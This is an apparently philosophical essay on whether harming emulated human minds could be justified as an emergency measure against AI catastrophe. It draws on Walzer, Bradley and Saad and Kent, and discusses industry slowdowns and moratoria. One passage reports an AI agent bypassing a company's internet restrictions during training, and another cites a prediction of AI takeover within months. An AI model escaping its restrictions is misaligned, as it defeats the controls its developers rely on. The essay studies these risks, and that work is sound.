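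Bradley and Saad put the burden of proof on whoever does the harm. They point out that people have often committed atrocities against outsiders in the name of their own group's interests, so we should be skeptical of such claims by default. The laboratory would have to explain why each alternative fails, rather than its critics having to prove that one will succeed. This seems right, since the laboratory chooses to do the harm and Emma has no chance to argue her side. But neuroscientists would find this hard to do, because many of the alternatives are political and neuroscientists have no special ability to predict whether a treaty will fail.

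### Slowing down in 2026

AI companies can slow down if they want to, and two of them briefly did in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an AI agent had bypassed the company's internet restrictions during a training run and reached a public chatbot service. The pause shows that a leading company can stop its most advanced work when something alarms it enough, and that the work can start again within two weeks.

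In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first main stage of training) by at least six weeks. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

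Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks his group's model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

Amodei also wants AI companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimated how long such waits would postpone two stages of automation if companies kept to them throughout the period of fastest progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model from Lifland's group to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

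| Length of the wait | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The delays are short because companies would keep doing research with the best model they already use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" in his earlier essay, and that his proposals would gain less time than that. Häggström, who had compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 near a cliff in fog, now thinks he should have said 85 instead of 50. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the whole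 industry needed to slow down in a predictable way that others could verify.

The companies' actions in 2026 were much too weak to prevent a catastrophe. But the companies chose how long to wait, and they could have waited longer. The short delays are evidence of what they were willing to do, which may be much less than they could do.

### Laws and treaties

A law could slow every company in a country at once, so no company would fall behind its domestic rivals by being careful. In the United States, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that Republicans have done little because President Trump opposes regulation, but that this could change when Democrats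 take control of both houses of Congress in January.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on advanced AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

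Lifland thinks an American slowdown alone would not be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years and the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that beginning with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's long-term plan puts international agreement first.

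Some people inside the industry have made similar proposals. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on the agreements that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading companies would have to join and credibly show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he doubted the company meant it (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). In November, Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are much better (Mowshowitz, *Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026). He thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

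### Unlikely or unavailable?

A defender of harmful research could say none of this will happen. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely.

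The important claim for last resort is that a halt to AI development is infeasible. If a halt is possible but would delay new medicines, it is still an alternative, and waiting longer for medicines is not a supreme emergency. If people can build AI safely, that is an alternative too.

Whether a politically unlikely option counts as unavailable depends on who is claiming that nothing else is left to try. A government that could stop AI development but decides not to can't claim that harmful research is its last resort, just as someone who refuses to lend a boat to a rescue party can't claim that no boat was available. An AI company has a somewhat better case, because it controls only its own work. A university has the best case of the three, because its staff have to take the politicians' refusal as given.

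But even the university can try to persuade people, and its chances may be better than they look. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The memo's author guesses that if emulations were useful, the world would have a 10 percent chance of managing a moratorium. Suppose a moratorium would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, the same reduction the author assumes for emulations that arrive in time. A campaign that raised the chance of a moratorium from 10 to 11 percent would then lower the risk by 0.1 points without making anyone suffer, as much as the whole emulation program would lower it on the same guesses.

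Developing a human brain emulation would probably take even longer than political action. If Christiano is right about the next 6 to 12 months, a law that takes 18 months to take effect would come too late, and so would a human emulation. If the first human emulation arrives in the late 2040s, American voters will have elected about ten more Congresses by then. The defender needs a case in between, where AI soon becomes good enough to do most of the neuroscience, the catastrophe doesn't happen for another year or so, and politicians still refuse to act. That could happen, but nobody can know today that it will.

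### Research that does less harm

If every attempt to slow AI down had failed and emulation still offered some hope, the laboratory would have to choose the least harmful research that could give it what it needs.

The laboratory could start with people who already exist. To get more alignment work done, it could hire about 200 senior professionals for the cost of running one emulation at human speed, and those professionals would be free to quit. To learn about human values, researchers can study living people, and the memo's author thinks language models have already learned a great deal about them from human writing. None of this gives researchers a mind they can rewind and test again, but it is hard to say in advance how much they would gain from that.

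Emulating a mouse would probably do less harm than emulating a person. But an emulated mouse might feel pain, and Bradley and Saad note that the work may require experiments in which living animals suffer. A mouse also can't show whether a person would keep her values after engineers made her more intelligent.

Engineers might instead try to build an emulation that can't suffer. They could watch for brain states that correspond to pain in humans and prevent them. Bradley and Saad doubt this would work for Emma, because she spends much of her training in states no human brain has been in, and scientists might not recognize suffering in those states. Disabling her pain center could damage her ability to function. A company also has a reason to hide suffering rather than prevent it. A laboratory in an emergency might accept a less capable emulation and let outsiders inspect it. But deceiving,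 confining or deleting someone can be wrong even if they don't suffer.

Another idea is to design a subject who wants to take part. Bradley and Saad discuss an example from the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza called Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument that dives into the sun to collect data. It is designed to want this and to feel immense pleasure as it dies. Even this case is morally doubtful, and the approach would not help Emma's makers, who can't give her such values from the start. They have to shape her through long training, which is when most of the harm happens.

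The most promising design uses a volunteer who can stop at any time. Bradley and Saad think Emma could not give valid consent. Engineers would have to shape her mind before she could agree to it, and they deceive her too thoroughly for her to make an informed choice. Her mind also changes so much that agreeing once would not show that she still agreed later. Bradley and Saad would demand stronger evidence of consent than for routine medical treatment, as doctors do when someone offers a kidney to a stranger.

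These objections are weaker if the emulation is a faithful copy of one adult. The volunteer could agree before the scan, and the copy would remember agreeing. If the copy changed its mind, the laboratory could pause it, store it safely and later restart it in decent conditions. This is an inference from Bradley and Saad, who discuss Emma, a composite of thousands of people. The volunteer would also have to accept the death of at least the original body, since current scanning methods destroy the brain.

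This design still wouldn't cover everything a laboratory might want to do. The first copies might be too confused to use their right to stop. Some safety tests work only if the subject doesn't know about them. A volunteer could agree in advance to some deception, as people in psychology experiments sometimes do, but a copy that believes it has escaped into the real world wouldn't know it was still in an experiment it could stop.

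A defender would therefore have to show that preventing the catastrophe depends on experiments that volunteers would refuse. The laboratory can't know what they would refuse until it asks them. Soldiers and firefighters accept terrible risks to save far fewer people than an AI catastrophe would kill. The more convincing the emergency is, the easier it should be to find volunteers, which makes it harder to excuse using people who never agreed.

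### The moratorium problem

The memo's author sees little use for emulations unless a global moratorium holds AI back. This makes harmful research hard to defend as an emergency measure. If AI development continues, the research is unlikely to succeed. While a moratorium holds, it prevents the catastrophe without hurting anyone, so the research is not a last resort. The danger is also not imminent while nobody is allowed to build the systems that would cause it. This argument is an inference from the memo's findings and Walzer's conditions.

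Emma's story has the same feature, since OpenMind creates her decades into a ban on more advanced AI. The company could hardly excuse this by saying that AI was about to destroy humanity and there was no time to think.

The best reply is that a fragile moratorium only delays the danger. Computers would keep getting cheaper, governments would change, and some country or company might eventually cheat. People who expect a moratorium to fail should use the time to prepare. If an enhanced emulation could protect humanity permanently, it might be foolish to put off building it until the moratorium failed.

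This is a good reason to keep working during a moratorium, but harmful work needs a more specific justification. If the moratorium lasted for decades, researchers would have time to look for something better. The reply is strongest if the moratorium will last just long enough for researchers to finish the emulation and then fail, but probably nobody could predict that.

People could also strengthen the moratorium. Suppose it has a 2 percent chance of collapsing each month, or about 22 percent over a year. If better inspections halved the monthly chance, the yearly chance would fall to about 11 percent. The extra time would help everyone working on the problem, including those who study volunteers or ordinary neurons.

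When the moratorium begins also matters, because the one-year plan for building an emulation depends on human-level AI. If governments stopped AI development before it reached that level, emulation might take decades. The moratorium would have to last that long, and by then it would be hard to call fragile. If governments waited for human-level AI, they would have to stop development when companies had the most to gain from continuing and AI might already be dangerous.

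### The race argument

Finally, a laboratory might say that if it refuses to do the research, someone less scrupulous will. AI companies already reason this way about AI itself. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates this with an example in which a careful company that builds advanced AI quickly has an 80 percent chance of things going well, while its rivals have a 60 percent chance. In that case, the careful company makes the world less safe by stopping alone.

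Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would do better if they cooperated. The commenter's numbers leave out the possibility that everyone slows down, which would be better than either kind of race if it raised the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that people must coordinate to slow down to survive.

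The race argument partly defeats itself when applied to emulation research. If a rival will build the emulation anyway, and the emulation can prevent the catastrophe, the first laboratory doesn't have to hurt anyone. The laboratory could reply that the rival would treat its subjects worse or use the emulation to seize power. But it would then have to show that finishing first would stop the rival, and a company that loses a race can still build its own emulation.

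Bradley and Saad consider a version in which OpenMind argues that treating Emma well would let less ethical companies capture the market, which would be worse for emulations in general. They answer that this reasoning is "perversely self-fulfilling," because if every company acts on it, they all race and justify each other's fears. There would be much less of a race if every company treated its emulations well. They add that OpenMind, as the leader, has a special duty not to start or intensify such a race.

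They admit that this may not settle the matter, since the ethics of technological races is difficult. One company can't make the others ignore the argument, and a company that is far behind may have no influence on them at all. But their answer works well against a leader, and whoever first tried to emulate a human would be in the lead. Fewer than 500 people in the world now work specifically on brain emulation. If one laboratory harmed emulated people because it feared a future rival, every other laboratory could cite an actual rival as a reason to do the same.

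## The people harmed and what they are owed

Suppose a laboratory met every condition discussed so far: the danger is real and close, the research has a fair chance of averting it, and nothing less harmful would do. The staff would still be relying on a permission that Walzer worked out with a different kind of victim in mind, mainly German civilians, whose country was trying to conquer Europe. An emulated person belongs to no attacking country, and she exists only because the laboratory made her.

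### Enemy civilians, bystanders and people made to be used

Walzer uses occupied France to test whether it matters that the victims are on the enemy's side. Allied airmen killed many French people while attacking military targets, but they did not deliberately aim at French homes. Walzer is sure that if winning had required them to, everyone would have found the decision harder, because the Allies were fighting on France's behalf. But he denies that French civilians had a stronger right to live than German ones. More people in German cities may have shared responsibility for Nazism, but a bomber cannot pick them out. Killing the others for what their government did treats a people and its rulers as one, as totalitarians do.

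If German civilians were innocent, only the danger could justify killing them, and the same danger could justify killing a bystander. Walzer accepts this, since he thinks leaders may override even a neutral country's rights in a real emergency. Norway shows the harm this can do. Germany invaded the day after Britain mined Norwegian waters, and Britain could not defend the country it had helped to make vulnerable. Germany kept its supply of iron ore, and Norway ended up under a fascist government.

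Enemy civilians still differ from bystanders in a practical way. The German government could have ended the raids by surrendering, and the raids were partly meant to make it do so. But neither Emma nor anyone representing her could do anything to remove the laboratory's reason for experimenting on her.

The permission is harder to extend to people whom the laboratory creates in order to use them. One argument for extending it is that they have less to complain about than a German child killed in the bombing. The child would have lived without the bombing, whereas Emma would never have existed without the research. But parents who had a daughter in order to sell one of her kidneys could not excuse themselves by pointing out that she would otherwise not exist.

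Bradley and Saad think creating Emma is itself a wrong. OpenMind makes her for its own purposes, foresees that it will harm her, and knows that most of the harm will not be for her benefit. It cannot appeal to the value of parenthood, because a company does not have a life that raising a child could improve. It also cannot appeal to a general freedom to create new people, since it thinks Emma is dangerous and restricts her own freedom to make copies of herself. These arguments do not imply that people should stop having children.

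The laboratory may also have specific duties to the people it makes. Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, describes a supreme emergency as a case where leaders violate the rights of people to whom they have only a general duty, in order to protect people to whom they have a specific one. A British minister, for example, had specific duties to the British and only general duties to the Germans. A private laboratory would be in the reverse position. Like everyone else, it has a general duty to the humanity it would be protecting, but if creating someone gives you duties to her, it has specific duties to Emma, whom it would be harming. A government that ran the laboratory would have specific duties to both Emma and its citizens. Coleman is writing about war, so applying this account to a laboratory is an inference.

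Walzer comes closest to discussing people used as instruments in his chapter on nuclear deterrence. The Christian ethicist Paul Ramsey had imagined a state that ended road deaths by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. He thought that threatening to destroy cities used innocent people in the same way. Walzer agrees that the threat is immoral, but points out that people living under it lead normal lives, while the babies would probably be traumatized for life. He doubts that anyone would accept deterrence for long if it meant confining millions of people or killing them periodically. Emma is in much the same position as the babies.

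If the supreme emergency permission covers enemy civilians, it should also cover bystanders, but it does not follow that it covers people whom the laboratory creates. The number of victims is also a problem, because a laboratory can always make more copies, whereas a bombing campaign can kill only the people who live in the enemy's cities.

### Self-defense, compensation and consent

People who harm emulated subjects might try to avoid relying on an emergency at all, by arguing that they do the subjects no wrong.

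Self-defense is the weakest of these arguments. OpenMind deletes many copies of Emma while she is still too confused to threaten anyone. Even later she poses no immediate threat, and Bradley and Saad compare deleting her to assassinating innocent scientists because someone could misuse their abilities. If she is more dangerous than an ordinary scientist, that is because OpenMind created her knowing the risk. In the emergency version, the danger comes from AI systems elsewhere, so she is even less of a threat. If an enhanced emulation did eventually attack people, as it might, self-defense would justify stopping it then, but not the years of experiments beforehand.

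Bradley and Saad think the best defense of the deletions is that the copies may be so badly off that deleting them is a kindness. But this defense applies only if the company has already made their lives miserable, so it cannot help justify the whole program.

The company might instead try to make up for the harm with good experiences, which Schwitzgebel calls hedonic offsetting. Free-range farming is a familiar example, since the farmer gives the cow a pleasant life before killing it. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for such offsetting, because most people buy cheaper meat rather than free-range.

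They also deny that offsetting a harm removes the wrong. In an example they quote from Schwitzgebel, you punch a colleague in the nose and then point out that you once supported her pay raise. The raise may have done her more good than the punch did harm, but you still wronged her. A benefit to one person also doesn't compensate another, just as a thief doesn't repay you by giving a stranger a generous gift. Emma's final version might have a wonderful life, but that would not compensate the thousands of earlier copies that the engineers frightened and deleted.

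Valid consent would be a much better defense, but Emma cannot consent before she exists, and afterward OpenMind deceives her too thoroughly for her consent to be valid. A company might try to design an emulation that wants to serve. Schwitzgebel and Garza object that a being who gladly dies for something trivial lacks self-respect, and that its makers wrong it by designing it that way. This objection is weaker in an emergency, because preventing extinction is not trivial. But Bradley and Saad think Emma should have the chance to reflect on her values and change them, and OpenMind makes her averse to doing so.

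A subject who gives valid consent waives the right that the emergency argument would override, so the argument is needed only for subjects who refuse, cannot understand the question, or are never asked. Defending the research by describing brave volunteers would be misleading if the permission were then used on subjects who have not consented.

Conscription is a more serious challenge, because states force people to risk their lives in war without their consent. If a government may draft a 19-year-old to stop an invasion, perhaps it may draft an emulation to stop an AI catastrophe. But conscripts usually belong to the community they defend, and they can share in its safety if they survive. Emma cannot vote, own property or make a contract, and the laboratory may delete her before the danger has passed. The power to conscript soldiers also doesn't entitle a government to torture them, and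 people rightly remember wartime medical experiments on prisoners as crimes, even when the doctors hoped to save soldiers' lives.

### Counting copies and years

Even in an emergency, the harm has to be proportionate to the disaster it might avert. The bombing killed at least 305,000 people. If each would otherwise have lived another 40 years, together they lost about 12 million years of life. Emma's second round of testing alone takes 10 billion subjective years, roughly 800 times as long.

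This comparison is rough, because a year of office work under false beliefs is not as bad as losing a year of life. But even if only 1 percent of the years in the second round were as bad as a lost year, the harm would equal 100 million lost years, about eight times the loss from the bombing.

Extinction would be far worse than either. If 8 billion people each lost 40 years, the total would be 320 billion years. But the research might fail, so we have to multiply this by its chance of success. That chance is about one in 1,000, based on the guesses in the memo on emulation and the AI transition, so the expected saving is 320 million years. Ten billion years of serious mistreatment would be about 31 times as much. Even with a one-in-40 chance, the expected saving would be only 8 billion years.

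The result changes if only a small part of the testing is bad for the emulations, or if the laboratory does much less of it. Fifty emulations running at five times human speed for a year would live through 250 subjective years. A small program could therefore pass the proportionality test that OpenMind's program fails. Counting every future generation as well could make almost any amount of testing look proportionate, which is a good reason not to rely on this arithmetic alone.

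Adding up years also leaves out deaths. If a laboratory ran a million copies for an hour each and then deleted them, the copies would live about 114 years in total. But if each copy is a separate person, the laboratory would have killed more than three times as many people as the bombing did. A sensible measure would have to count the people killed as well as how long and how badly they suffered.

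It is also unclear whether a thousand identical copies count as a thousand people. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) imagines that Alice, aged 21, is dying of a disease that has spared her brain. Scientists can scan her brain and let her live out a good life inside an isolated computer. They could run the same life many times, or give one life each to the same number of different patients. If we just add up the value of each life, the two plans are equally good.

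Kent finds this hard to believe and describes two alternatives. Under what he calls replication futility, running Alice's life again adds nothing. Under replication inferiority, it adds less than running a different person's life would. Futility is worth taking seriously partly because it is hard to say what counts as a separate run. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, you could describe one computer as several by imagining each of its wires split lengthwise. Kent adds that a tiny glitch, such as a slightly different shade in one spot of Alice's vision, could hardly turn a worthless repetition into a valuable one. So whatever we decide about identical copies should also apply to nearly identical ones.

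The choice between these views could greatly change the amount of harm counted. Suppose a laboratory frightens 1,000 nearly identical copies for a month each. That amounts to about 83 years of fear if every copy counts fully, but one month if repetition adds nothing.

But Kent is writing about good lives, and his reasons are less convincing for bad ones. A billion identical Alices may be less interesting than a billion different people, but suffering can be bad even when it duplicates someone else's. If emulations are deterministic, as Kent assumes, repeating an experiment exactly would also produce the same result, so the laboratory would have little reason to do it. The researchers would want to change the situation to see how Alice reacted, and the copies would then have different experiences. Until someone settles whether identical copies count separately, it seems fairer to count each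 one than to let the laboratory assume that most of its victims don't matter.

Some harms may be missing from the calculation. Bradley and Saad warn of "alien harms," which people cannot suffer or imagine, so Emma's makers might not know what to measure.

### Right to act and still guilty

Suppose the harm was proportionate and the research was justified. Most moral theories would imply that the researchers did nothing wrong. Walzer disagrees, because he thinks leaders can have *dirty hands*, meaning they were right to act but are still guilty of a wrong.

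*Political Action* (Walzer 1973) describes a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. When he goes to the colony to negotiate, he learns that rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to explode within 24 hours. His forces have captured a rebel leader who probably knows where they are. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, but he orders the man tortured to save the people in the buildings. Walzer thinks the politician made the right choice and committed a moral crime, and that he shows he is still a good man by admitting his guilt.

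The stakes in this example are far lower than the death of a community, which is where Walzer later set the threshold for getting one's hands dirty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Anyone who used the earlier essay to defend harming Emma would also have to explain why she should be treated like a rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are.

The philosopher Kai Nielsen thinks it is confused to say that a leader who chooses the lesser evil has still done wrong. In his view, the leader has done the right thing, and feeling guilty doesn't make him guilty. This avoids the apparent contradiction of saying that someone ought to do what he ought not to do.

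Walzer replies to this kind of view with the example of a firing squad. Officers sometimes load a few of the rifles with blanks so that no soldier knows whether he fired a fatal shot. If the execution is just, the trick is welcome because it spares innocent soldiers pointless guilt. But suppose a soldier believes the prisoner is innocent and shoots anyway for some important reason. If the chance that his rifle held a blank is enough to comfort him, he cannot take his belief very seriously.

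Automation could have the same effect in a laboratory. Software makes most of the changes to Emma's mind, so no engineer has to frighten her personally. This might make the work easier to bear, but if the staff believe she is a person, it should not make them feel innocent.

Walzer also asks what penalty a guilty leader should face. The sociologist Max Weber described a politician who knowingly gives up his soul for his work and suffers for it. Walzer distrusts this picture because the politician decides for himself how much to suffer, and may be a hypocrite. He prefers the view in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, in which Russian terrorists kill for their cause and accept execution. Walzer doesn't want leaders to die, but he thinks a definite crime calls for a fixed penalty, and that undergoing it can clear the person's guilt.

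Usually nobody is in a position to punish a head of government for such a crime, but courts could try the directors of a laboratory. A country could keep harmful emulation research illegal and let the directors argue afterward that they had no choice. This would also test their sincerity, because someone who believes that everyone will die without the experiment should be willing to risk prison for it.

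### The treatment of Arthur Harris

Britain imposed a kind of penalty for the bombing, but mostly on the wrong people. Walzer describes how the government slighted Bomber Command after the campaign ended. Its leader, Arthur Harris, did not receive a peerage, as other famous commanders did, and he left resentfully for Rhodesia. A plaque in Westminster Abbey listed the dead pilots of Fighter Command, but there was none for the bomber crews, who had suffered far heavier losses.

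Walzer sees some value in Britain's refusal to honor Harris. Churchill never admitted that the bombing was wrong, and the refusal was at least a small step back toward the rules the country had broken. Strictly speaking, Harris is not an example of dirty hands, because most of the bombing he directed was not justified. But British leaders seem to have thought it was necessary, though not something they could be proud of.

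One objection is that this moved the guilt from the people who chose the policy to the people who carried it out. Harris felt like a scapegoat, and Walzer agrees that Harris and his crews had a legitimate complaint. Their government had told them the raids were necessary and right, then treated them as if they had done something shameful. Churchill was ultimately responsible for the policy, but people remembered him as the man who saved the country.

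Walzer thinks Churchill should have told the public about the moral wrongs committed to secure their survival. He could have praised the courage of the bomber crews while insisting that nobody could take pride in what they had done. That would have been fairer to the crews and acknowledged the Germans they killed, whereas denying Harris a title did nothing for the people of Hamburg.

A laboratory could easily repeat Britain's mistake. If the research succeeded, the public might treat its directors as heroes and blame the technicians who ran the tests. Walzer cites Machiavelli's remark that good people are rarely willing to use wicked means, so leaders often rely on people with fewer scruples. In Bradley and Saad's story, the employees who object to creating emulations tend to leave OpenMind quietly. The people who remain are then the least likely to notice when the work has gone too far.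 Any penalty should therefore start with whoever authorized the experiments, although this would not excuse a technician who was needlessly cruel.

### What emulated people are owed

Walzer cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's suggestion that someone who breaks a moral rule for a good reason may still have a "duty to make reparations". This is compatible with what Bradley and Saad say about offsetting, because compensation can be owed even if it doesn't erase the wrong.

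The laboratory should at least tell the truth about what it did. Walzer thinks looking away from a necessary killing doubles the crime, partly because people then forget the victims. For emulated subjects, telling the truth would mean recording every copy, including how long she ran, what the researchers did to her and why they deleted her. Without such a record, people outside the laboratory might never know she had existed.

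Surviving copies could receive much more. The laboratory could stop deceiving them, let them leave its experiments, and give them a decent life with legal rights and some control over their own copying and editing. At the prices in the memo on the AI transition, running one emulation at human speed costs about $70 million a year, so a 40-year life would cost about $2.8 billion. Prices would probably fall, but a laboratory that planned to create thousands of subjects should not promise to look after them unless it could pay.

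Whether restoring a deleted copy would compensate her depends on what the engineers saved. If they saved her state just before deleting her, they could start her again, and she might reasonably regard the gap as a long sleep. If they kept only a version from a year earlier, the restored person would not remember that year. She might be glad to be alive, but restoring her probably would not compensate the person who lived through the experiments. If they saved nothing, nobody is left to compensate.

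Backing up everyone is not a complete answer either. Bradley and Saad point out that backups reduce the risk of wrongful destruction but may multiply wrongful creation, since each restart could put another person into the same bad situation. Someone also has to decide how often to back up each person and make sure nobody ever destroys the saved versions.

A restored copy should be able to learn what happened to her, even if it would upset her. She might forgive the researchers. Walzer says that the victims of a political crime may absolve whoever committed it, but that history cannot. But Emma's forgiveness would mean little if the engineers had edited her to be forgiving. She also could not forgive them on behalf of the copies they had deleted.

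Protection matters more than any of these remedies because it could prevent some of the harm. Bradley and Saad propose legal protections for AI systems that merit moral consideration and discuss appointing a company officer to defend Emma's interests. They think such an officer would probably be necessary but not nearly enough, because the company cannot protect her once other people are using her. They also suggest taxing the mistreatment of systems that might have moral interests. A tax could discourage a company that wanted cheap labor, but it would hardly deter people who thought they were saving the world. Emergency research would need an outside guardian with access to every copy and the power to stop an experiment.

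### When the permission ends

If harmful experiments are permissible only because of an emergency, they should stop once people have averted the catastrophe, even if more experiments would produce a better or safer emulation. They should also stop if someone finds a less harmful method, or if the results show that the research will not work.

It may be hard to tell when an AI emergency is over. Walzer writes that nuclear weapons have made supreme emergency "a permanent condition," and AI could do the same, because people will not forget how to build dangerous systems. Walzer reluctantly tolerates nuclear deterrence partly because it has harmed nobody so far. That reason would not apply to a permanent program that harms people every day.

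A research program is harder to stop than a single act. The bombing of Germany went on long after its original justification had gone, even though someone had to order each raid. Automated experiments could continue without new orders until someone stopped them. Each result would suggest another test, and the staff could always say that the next one might be the one that mattered. The laboratory would also have a valuable product, and so a commercial reason to keep improving it.

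The victims would also be easy to ignore. An emulated person could suffer for a century in a data center without anyone in the next room noticing, whereas Germans could see their bombed cities and critics in Britain could read about them. Walzer suggests that people might have looked harder for an alternative to nuclear deterrence if it had been more painful to live with.

Stopping one program might not be enough, because others may copy it. Walzer calls the British raids "the crucial precedent" for the firebombing of Japanese cities and then for the atomic bombs. A single fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed an estimated 100,000 people. If a laboratory tormented emulated people to prevent extinction and the public accepted it, another might do the same to cure a disease or win a war.

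The permission would be safer if it ended automatically. An outside body could approve one experiment at a time, with a fixed number of copies and subjective hours, and the laboratory would have to make its case again before doing more. This would be slow, but an emergency too short for reviewing an experiment would probably also be too short for building an emulation.

The laboratory would still have obligations after the last experiment. Britain could stop bombing Germany by keeping its crews on the ground, but a laboratory that turned off its computers and wiped them would kill everyone it had been experimenting on.
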